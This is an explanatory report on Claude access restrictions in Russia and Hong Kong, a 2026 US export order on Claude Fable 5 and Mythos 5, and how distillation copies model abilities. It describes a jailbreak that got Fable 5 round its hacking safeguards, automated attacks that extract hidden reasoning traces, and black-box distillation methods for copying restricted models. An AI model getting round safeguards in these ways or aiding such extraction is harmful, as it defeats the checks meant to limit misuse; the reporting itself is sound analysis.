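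Early reports disagreed about whether the October wave had reached Russia. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026) found few complaints there. Inc. Russia reported mass closures from the same date and named some of the people who had published their letters, including managers at Yandex and the bank Sber. The letters are better evidence than the lack of complaints in the first days. Because those managers work for Russian companies, Anthropic's rules would exclude them even if they moved to a country Anthropic serves.

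Inc. Russia reports that the blocked users included subscribers who paid $200 a month and had used a single foreign network address for more than a year. AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* describes the case of its own writer, who had always connected from one Finnish address and paid with his own Uzbek bank card. Both countries are on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Anthropic froze his account for "unusual activity" and rejected his appeal within three days, without telling him what the activity was. He thought the block was a mistake, but a Finnish address and an Uzbek card do not establish where he was, and if he was in Russia the block was correct.

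Anthropic may be using what people type, as well as how they connect, to enforce its country restrictions. In Kommersant's article *Claude выпутывается из VPN*, Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian technology company, says Anthropic's documents mention signals in the content, such as Russian-language comments in code. If he is right, this method would also flag Russian-speaking programmers in Kazakhstan or Germany, whom the rules allow.

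### Passports, privacy and lost work

In late October, Meduza reported that users had lost their accounts after showing a Russian passport during verification. Reports about Chinese passports conflict. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some users said their accounts were closed after they showed one, while others said they could still use Claude.

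These accounts could mean that Anthropic treats a passport as a proxy for location, in which case it is excluding émigrés whom its own policy permits. However, EconoTimes notes that an identity check can follow a connection from an unsupported region, so the people Anthropic asks for a passport may already be under suspicion. If a user's connection already looks Russian, it would be reasonable to treat a Russian passport as confirmation that they are in Russia. Testing these explanations would require comparing users with the same connection patterns but different passports, and only Anthropic and its contractor hold that data.

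Anyone who thinks Anthropic has wrongly excluded them can submit an appeal form. Kommersant reports that appeals seldom succeed, and cites experts who say Anthropic often upholds its decision. The low success rate would be fair if most of those who appeal are in Russia or Hong Kong, but nobody outside the company knows how many are.

Privacy was the first objection when the checks began. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum information and doesn't train models on the documents. Its contractor Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic staff can view them when they need to, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal demands, so its answer only partly reassures an émigré who worries about which governments might see her passport.

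The restrictions affect some customers more than others. Lam relays Reuters reports that Goldman Sachs removed Claude for its bankers in Hong Kong by April and that JPMorgan took similar steps in June. Banks of that size can move staff to another tool, but a freelancer who kept client notes and half-finished reports in Claude may lose access to them. In its October letters, Anthropic offered to let users export their conversation history, which preserves the text but doesn't spare them the weeks of rebuilding a way of working. Some of those users have turned to proxy resellers, which leaves Anthropic with even less information about who they are.

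### What outsiders can confirm

Anyone can read the rules and compare archived versions, as Meduza did. The published letters show that Anthropic closed accounts in Hong Kong and Russia. The number of accounts it closed is unknown, as is the share of legitimate customers it wrongly flagged (the false positive rate).

MWS AI, a Russian AI company that may gain customers if Claude becomes unavailable, made the boldest estimate. Al-Yusifi (2026), in *До 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с блокировкой аккаунтов*, relayed its claims that about nine in ten active accounts in Russia faced restrictions in November and that fewer than 5 percent of users asked to verify themselves succeeded. MWS AI drew on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users, and its nine in ten includes people whom Anthropic merely asked for identification. Even if the figures are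 right, they cover only users inside Russia. The rules exclude all of these users, so a working location test would be expected to produce a low pass rate. The company said it could not estimate the effect on Russians living abroad, the people a faulty test would harm.

There is even less evidence about how the ownership rule is enforced. The account closures that users have described concern individuals and their connections, cards and passports, and do not show whether Anthropic has ever traced a customer like the Singapore software firm to its owner in Shenzhen. If such a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Microsoft, it deals directly with the cloud company, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear how Anthropic would enforce the rule there. An outsider could use company registers to establish that the policy bars a suspected subsidiary, but would need the provider's customer records to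 find out whether it has an account.

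## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's own rules depend on where a customer is and who owns it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to screen users of two new models by nationality and immigration status. Anthropic said it had no way to do this and switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before anyone had tried to screen users this way.

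### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, which by then included roughly 200 organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Fable 5 was for the general public, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that customers could buy it on the first day through Anthropic's API, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other platforms.

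A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance.

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China.

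Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and The Straits Times ran its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get "an individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners inside the United States, and it would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

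That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. HSF Kramer reports that the department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic has described the order as effective immediately and has not mentioned that deadline. Any customer could confirm the shutdown by sending a request and seeing it fail. If Anthropic had blocked only foreign nationals, nobody could have checked the result without its customer records.

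### The reasons each side gave

The government said little in public, and the Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg. The letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Two days after the letter, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's conduct, saying that its reaction to concerns about vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

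Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, that it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

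Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them produced the same demonstration. If so, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 would not have kept that capability from them.

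However, those are the company's own tests. The public reporting summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises the more serious concern that the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking ability, including the discovery of unknown flaws. The two accounts are compatible if the government was worried about what the bypass could unlock and Anthropic was describing what it had unlocked so far.

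Neither concern has much to do with nationality, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners. The most likely reason the order barred only foreigners is that Lutnick was using export law, which gives his department power over releases to foreigners but no general power to recall a product. Neither side mentioned distillation in its explanation, although the Chinese developer Moonshot is separately accused of using Fable 5.

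### Who is a "foreign person"?

Anthropic's statements refer to "foreign nationals", but the letter used the regulatory term "foreign person". Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are foreign nationals but not foreign persons, because they count as US persons. An Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, for example, stops being a foreign person the day she gets her green card but remains a foreign national.

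A passport check would therefore have misclassified some people. It would have excluded the engineer even after she got her green card, and an American who showed a second passport from Ireland. Anthropic's identity checks also accept driving licences, which a foreign student in Texas can have. To apply the legal definition, the company would have needed proof of citizenship or immigration status.

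The letter also made location relevant, because it required a licence for exports to any foreign destination as well as for releases to foreign persons. If access counts as an export, an American using Fable 5 in Paris would apparently have needed a licence too. Only US persons in the United States were clearly outside the order, so Anthropic would have had to establish both whether each user was a US person and where they were. It could not rely on network addresses to establish location, because a VPN can disguise where a user is.

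A US company's staff can include foreign persons. A Chicago law firm could have kept its contract with Anthropic and still caused a deemed export whenever a Canadian associate on a work visa logged in.

### What Anthropic would have needed to know

Anthropic says it suspended access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The table shows what blocking only foreign nationals would have required.

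| User | Information needed | Who was likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriber | Citizenship or immigration status, and current location | The user. Anthropic had asked only selected users for identity documents |
| Employee of a business customer | The same for every person with a login or access to the firm's API key | The employer, in its personnel files |
| Employee of a firm that buys through a cloud platform | The same, passed on by both the firm and the platform | The employer. The platform knew the firm but not necessarily its staff |
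| User of another company's product built on Fable 5 | The same for each of that company's users | Often nobody |
| Anthropic's own employee | Citizenship or immigration status, and place of work | Anthropic |

Anthropic's own staff were the only people it could have screened using records it probably already had. Applying the order to them would still have had a severe effect, because foreign nationals who worked on the models would have lost access to them.

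What is known about Anthropic's records supports its claim, though no outsider has audited the claim and the company had an interest in making the order look unworkable. Anthropic does not have the request logs for customers on Amazon's Bedrock. It described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and it could not have collected immigration papers from even a small fraction of them in an evening.

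Anthropic could have used a cruder filter, asking users to declare that they were US persons in the United States and blocking everyone else. The 2024 cloud proposal would have accepted a "reasonable belief" about a customer's identity, reached through set procedures. The reported wording of Lutnick's letter has no such standard, so a company that relied on users' declarations would have risked prosecution for every false one, and switching the models off was the only response that clearly complied.

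With more time, Anthropic could have required its business customers to check their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the order.

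### Approved organisations first, then everyone

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

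This exemption removed the need to check anyone's nationality. A French engineer at an approved American electricity company could use Mythos 5, and the company only had to confirm that she worked there. Anthropic could compare a short list of organisations with its accounts. The exemption also meant that Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5. The American public still had no access to Fable 5, although the order was never meant to exclude them.

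On the evening of 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards for testing.

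Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

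None of the announced commitments concerns users' nationality. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, and the company said it would restore access on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026), although the June executive order had disclaimed any approval requirement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

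### Is access to a model an export?

The letter rested on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

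Both provisions presuppose that the government is controlling an item and that the item is going somewhere. Either assumption could be challenged here.

The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else. Design files for a jet engine clearly fit, because they are information for building the engine. It is harder to say what Fable 5 is information for, and Lutnick did not say. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulatory definition has contained the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word plainly does not refer to chatbots.

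The argument over access is more important because it could affect the whole cloud industry. The letter contradicts BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on the remote use of software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier reasoning that a provider of rented computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The same reasoning applies to Fable 5, which stays on the provider's servers. An agency may change its interpretation of a rule, but BIS still had the three opinions on its website at the end of June.

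The department's best reply is that the model's answer does leave the server. If the answer is working attack code, the customer has received software that the government might be entitled to control. Mayer Brown allows for a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive outputs. That reading would support a licence requirement for certain answers, but it is a weak basis for one that also covers ordinary answers, such as help with a cover letter.

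A separate difficulty is that section 744.22(b) concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify such a broad licence requirement.

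Some advisers had expected regulators to take a broad view of remote access. In April, Alvarez & Marsal told data centres and cloud companies in *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) that every grant of API access to foreign persons from countries of concern could raise a compliance issue. The firm sells compliance advice, and its warning was specifically about access to controlled computing equipment.

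### The Remote Access Security Act

Opponents of the letter can also argue that BIS would not have needed a new law if it already had the power to control remote access. WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had called for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would extend export controls to remote access. The summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection.

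This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency arguably already has, and a bill that only one chamber has passed has no legal force.

The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House version went to the same committee. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reported in mid-November that the House bill had yet to clear the Senate. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

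In late November, lawmakers were discussing whether to add chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. He describes the Remote Access Security Act as creating a power to license remote access to equipment. Even if the Act passed, people could still dispute whether it covered a customer who never rents a chip and only asks a model questions.

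### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". It claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws.

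The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) describes the request as an attempt to keep Legion's business from being destroyed during the case.

A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion could use Fable 5 again. No court appears to have ruled on the order by December 2026. Courts are usually reluctant to decide whether an order was lawful once it no longer applies, though they sometimes make exceptions for government actions that are likely to recur. Whether access to a model is an export therefore remains unsettled, and the department could send a similar letter to another company.

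### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 exemption, OpenAI announced that it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It said it had shown officials GPT-5.6's abilities before launch and was limiting the release at their request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to vetted partners. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

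The department got this result without a licence requirement, so customers had no order to challenge. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such cooperation can be when a developer has just watched the government impose export controls on a competitor. The arrangement also excluded nearly all Americans, which a rule about foreigners would not have done.

Limiting access to named partners makes a restriction much easier to check. An auditor could compare the list given to the government with the accounts that had GPT-5.6 enabled, and any extra account would be a breach. The auditor would still have to rely on each partner to keep outsiders from using its account.

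### Whether a general rule followed

Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that all developers would know which models concerned the government. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published such a control on access to models. The main rule it published that autumn concerns hardware.

BIS (2026) announced that rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. It partly closes the gap for rented chips that Freshfields described in July. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already provides that much has 90 days to get a licence.

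The rule relies on customer records. A chip supplier must find out what checks the data centre runs on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.

The licence requirement covers model access only indirectly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it can apply when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. For example, a Singapore firm might run a model on rented chips in Malaysia and sell its services to a company in Beijing. If the computing power exceeds the threshold, the chip supplier may need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same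 interpretation. But the licence is for the chips, and an American developer that runs a model for the Beijing company on servers in Virginia has not exported any chips.

The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights. This was the only published control written specifically for the weights of models like Fable 5, and the Commerce Department removed it five months after claiming, in June, the power to stop foreigners from querying that model.

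## How training on a model's outputs copies its abilities

The controls described so far concern who may query a model. A company that may not use a model can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on answers that someone else collected from the restricted one (the teacher). Developers also distil their own models. OpenAI, for example, distilled its "mini" models from larger ones, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). How much a barred company gains depends on what it can get out of the teacher and how good its own model already is.

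### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give 90 percent to Canberra, 8 percent to Sydney and 2 percent to Melbourne. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text. The probabilities from a teacher model, the model being copied, contain more information, such as that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

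The AI newsletter Interconnects explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, where it meant training a student to match those probabilities. The standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T(v) × log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student assigns Canberra 30 percent, Sydney 60 percent and Melbourne 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.80. It would be zero if the two models' probabilities were identical. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over a very large number of positions in the training text.

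Developers usually mix this with ordinary training. In the version that He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, set out, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = (1 − α) × (ordinary next-token loss) + α × τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much weight the teacher gets. The temperature τ applies to both models' probabilities. Raising τ flattens them, so unlikely tokens such as Melbourne have more influence.

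An API customer usually can't use this method. As *SODA* (2026) points out, the method needs the model's probabilities, but someone who can only query a frontier model gets text. The customer sees "Canberra" but not the 8 percent probability for Sydney. He et al. add that the two models need compatible vocabularies, which is a problem when two companies' models split words differently. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights can calculate every probability.

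### Copying from text alone

The simplest substitute is to collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student on them. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Here, it raises the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer to a prompt. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the typical method when the developer has only the teacher's text.

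Training on the teacher's text is mathematically close to the original method. If a customer asked for Australia's capital a thousand times, about 900 answers would be Canberra and about 80 would be Sydney, because the model picks tokens according to its own probabilities. Averaged over many samples, the loss on the teacher's text equals the KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on the student, so both methods push the student in the same direction. The customer needs many more samples to get as precise a signal, though, and in practice nobody asks the same question a thousand times.

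A student model that trains only on the teacher's text can run into situations the text never covered when it writes for itself. If it makes a mistake in the second line of a proof, for example, it has to continue from a position that never appeared in the teacher's proofs. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

For hard problems, the final answer also leaves out most of the work. Reasoning models write out this work, including false starts and checks, in a reasoning trace before they answer. A developer can fine-tune a student model on traces in the same way as on answers. The student can then imitate each step of the method, which an answer such as "204" doesn't show. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls traces especially valuable training data for this reason.

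Many providers therefore hide the reasoning trace and show a summary. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, and that copiers get the reasoning by making the API behave in ways the provider did not intend. But summaries may protect less than he suggests. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that student models trained on summaries from commercial frontier models recovered "nontrivial capability". The paper also describes trace inversion, in which a separate model reconstructs detailed working from a target's summaries and answers.

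Customers can sometimes extract the hidden trace itself. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54 percent of the time. The company says the rate fell to 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards.

### Using the teacher as a grader

A developer can reduce exposure bias by having the student write its own attempts and the teacher judge them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A simple program can check the answer to a sum, but comparing attempts at a legal memo requires a person or a stronger model. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the student writes a group of responses, receives feedback derived from the teacher's text, and is updated before it writes the next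 group.

The number of queries to the teacher depends on how the student's answers are scored. According to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), a method called OVD repeatedly asks the teacher to score them, at substantial cost. GAD, introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, avoids this by training a separate critic to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The critic provides the scores, so the developer can reuse teacher answers that it collected once. *SODA* uses neither teacher scoring nor a critic, and instead compares the teacher's answers with a single snapshot of the student's.

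OVD would leave grading requests in the provider's usage logs for as long as the student trained. With GAD or *SODA*, the provider would see only a customer collecting answers, and the customer could have stopped months before training began.

Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as graders, because they could not afford to and would gain little. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of using Claude as a grader, but Lambert notes that the number of samples was very small.

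### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to copy a model's abilities by training on its text had limited success. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined open models fine-tuned on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT. The fine-tuning improved the models' style and ability to follow instructions, but it did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing these weaknesses, which were clear on other tests.

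Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, the model before any fine-tuning. They added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour. In 2023 few open base models came close to ChatGPT's, but Alibaba's Qwen models have since given copiers a much better starting point.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the reasoning model R1 and several smaller models that it had distilled from it. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing open models on about 800,000 examples and did no reinforcement learning on them. It owned the teacher, so it had the complete traces. Epoch AI compares the results for four sizes of Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

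| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. R1 has many more parameters in total, so the size gap between it and the 32-billion-parameter student is much larger than the table suggests. The smallest student scores fairly well on MATH but gets less than half of R1's score on the other two tests.

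DeepSeek's paper on R1 also compares distillation directly with reinforcement learning. The company trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by large-scale reinforcement learning alone, and that version scored 47.0 percent on AIME, about 25 points below the distilled one. However, the distilled model benefited from the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done on R1, an expense that a developer avoids by distilling another company's model.

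A few weeks later, Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) that a strong student needs very few examples. They collected reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models for about 59,000 questions, selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them. Its score on AIME rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and to 56.7 percent when they also forced it to keep reasoning for longer. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain from fine-tuning was seven problems. A thousand traces can't teach much mathematics, so the model had probably learned it during pretraining, and the traces got it to work at length and check its steps.

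### Skills, facts and the size of the student

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested separately whether a student model learns facts and whether it learns to combine them. This is hard to do with real text because nobody knows exactly what a model has read, so they invented the facts. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could know an entry only by having learned it. The students learned 20 tables and never saw five others.

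The skill was combining several lookups. The students had learned to chain lookups, using each result in the next step, but not to solve branching problems, in which a model works out separate parts, remembers the results and combines them later. Tang and Yang then trained one teacher on the five missing tables and another on branching problems, and distilled each into students with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters.

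The students of the branching teacher solved 79 percent of problems whose structure was new to them, compared with less than 1 percent in a control group. The students of the teacher with new facts correctly answered only 13 percent of simple questions about those facts and about half a percent of problems that required a chain of them.

In these runs the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each token, so an API customer could not have copied the procedure. Tang and Yang had also used the reverse of the formula above, which weights each mismatch by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. A student that gives the right answer almost no probability then receives almost no penalty for missing it. When they switched to the forward formula, one student's recall of the new facts rose from 11 to 54 percent and another's from 33 to 94 percent. The results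 were almost the same when the students trained on text the teacher wrote, which is closest to fine-tuning on API answers. A copier can therefore probably transfer facts through text, as long as it asks about each one. A skill takes fewer questions to copy because it carries over to problems that the copier never asked the teacher.

Tang and Yang's test on real material produced smaller effects. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a teacher that scored 85 percent on questions about events of 2026, its own score fell from 11.3 to 9.6 percent. With a mathematics teacher that scored 44 percent on recent competition problems, the student improved from 17.4 to 23.9 percent. The 13 additional problems it solved, out of 201, closed about a quarter of the gap to the teacher. The student that learned from the facts teacher also solved four more mathematics problems than before, so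 some of the gain may be noise or a general effect of the training.

He and colleagues found a similar difference between reasoning and facts when they distilled into a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of its training. When the model started untrained, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. After it had trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved its reasoning, but it learned fewer facts than it did from ordinary training on the same text. By then the model could recall 67 percent of the facts on which the teacher was most certain, but only 5 percent of those on which it was least certain. The facts it still lacked were therefore mostly ones on which the teacher gave a weak signal.

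They largely fixed this by using the teacher only on tokens where it was confident and ordinary training on the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, reasoning scores were 71 percent higher than with ordinary training, while factual recall was one percentage point lower. Someone who has only the teacher's text can't see how confident it was, but could ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

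*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested how much students of different sizes gain from matching the teacher's probabilities. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 points and one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. A 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing, and an 8-billion-parameter student lost a point. In coding, the gain shrank from 3.7 points for the smallest student to 0.6 for the largest. These figures measure the gain from one technique, so they are consistent with DeepSeek's results, in which larger students came closer to the teacher. If the pattern continues in larger models, a company with a strong student loses little without the teacher's probabilities.

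Distillation also works for long tasks in which a model uses tools. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected more than 200,000 records of AI agents fixing software in nine programming languages. Models trained on these records solved 61.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and 36.8 percent in the harder SWE-bench Pro. These scores partly reflect what the models could do before this training. The models probably also learned their teachers' errors. Both teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, are Chinese open-weight models, so a company could repeat the work without access to any American model.

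### What 800,000 answers cost

Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens, which is 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. If a provider charges $20 per million output tokens, those answers cost:

4,000 million tokens × $20 per million = $80,000

That would buy only the raw answers. The developer also has to pay for the prompts it sends, and Lambert says that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part. It also has to discard answers that are wrong or badly written. If it keeps one in four, it has to buy 3.2 million answers, and the bill rises to $320,000. The example also assumes that all 5,000 tokens reach the customer, which they won't if the provider hides the trace.

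The student's pretraining is a much larger omission. Before the later distillation began, the small model that He and colleagues used had been trained on a thousand times as many tokens as the 800,000 answers contain. Someone copying a model can avoid that expense by starting from an open-weight model, which someone else has already paid to pretrain.

Reinforcement learning after distillation requires still more resources. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. A student model gets some of the benefit of its teacher's reinforcement learning by training on the teacher's answers. To improve the student beyond what it has copied, its developer needs chips, practice tasks and reliable ways of scoring attempts.

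Even a large collection of a model's answers is cheap by the industry's standards. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic has accused, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its use of Claude. At $20 per million tokens, those would cost $2 million. Price alone is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model from collecting them.

### The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed

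Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation in China has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. The article is based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Researchers have used American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers have prepared the training material.

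In a November 2024 paper that Reuters described, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored that material before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for teams of AI agents.

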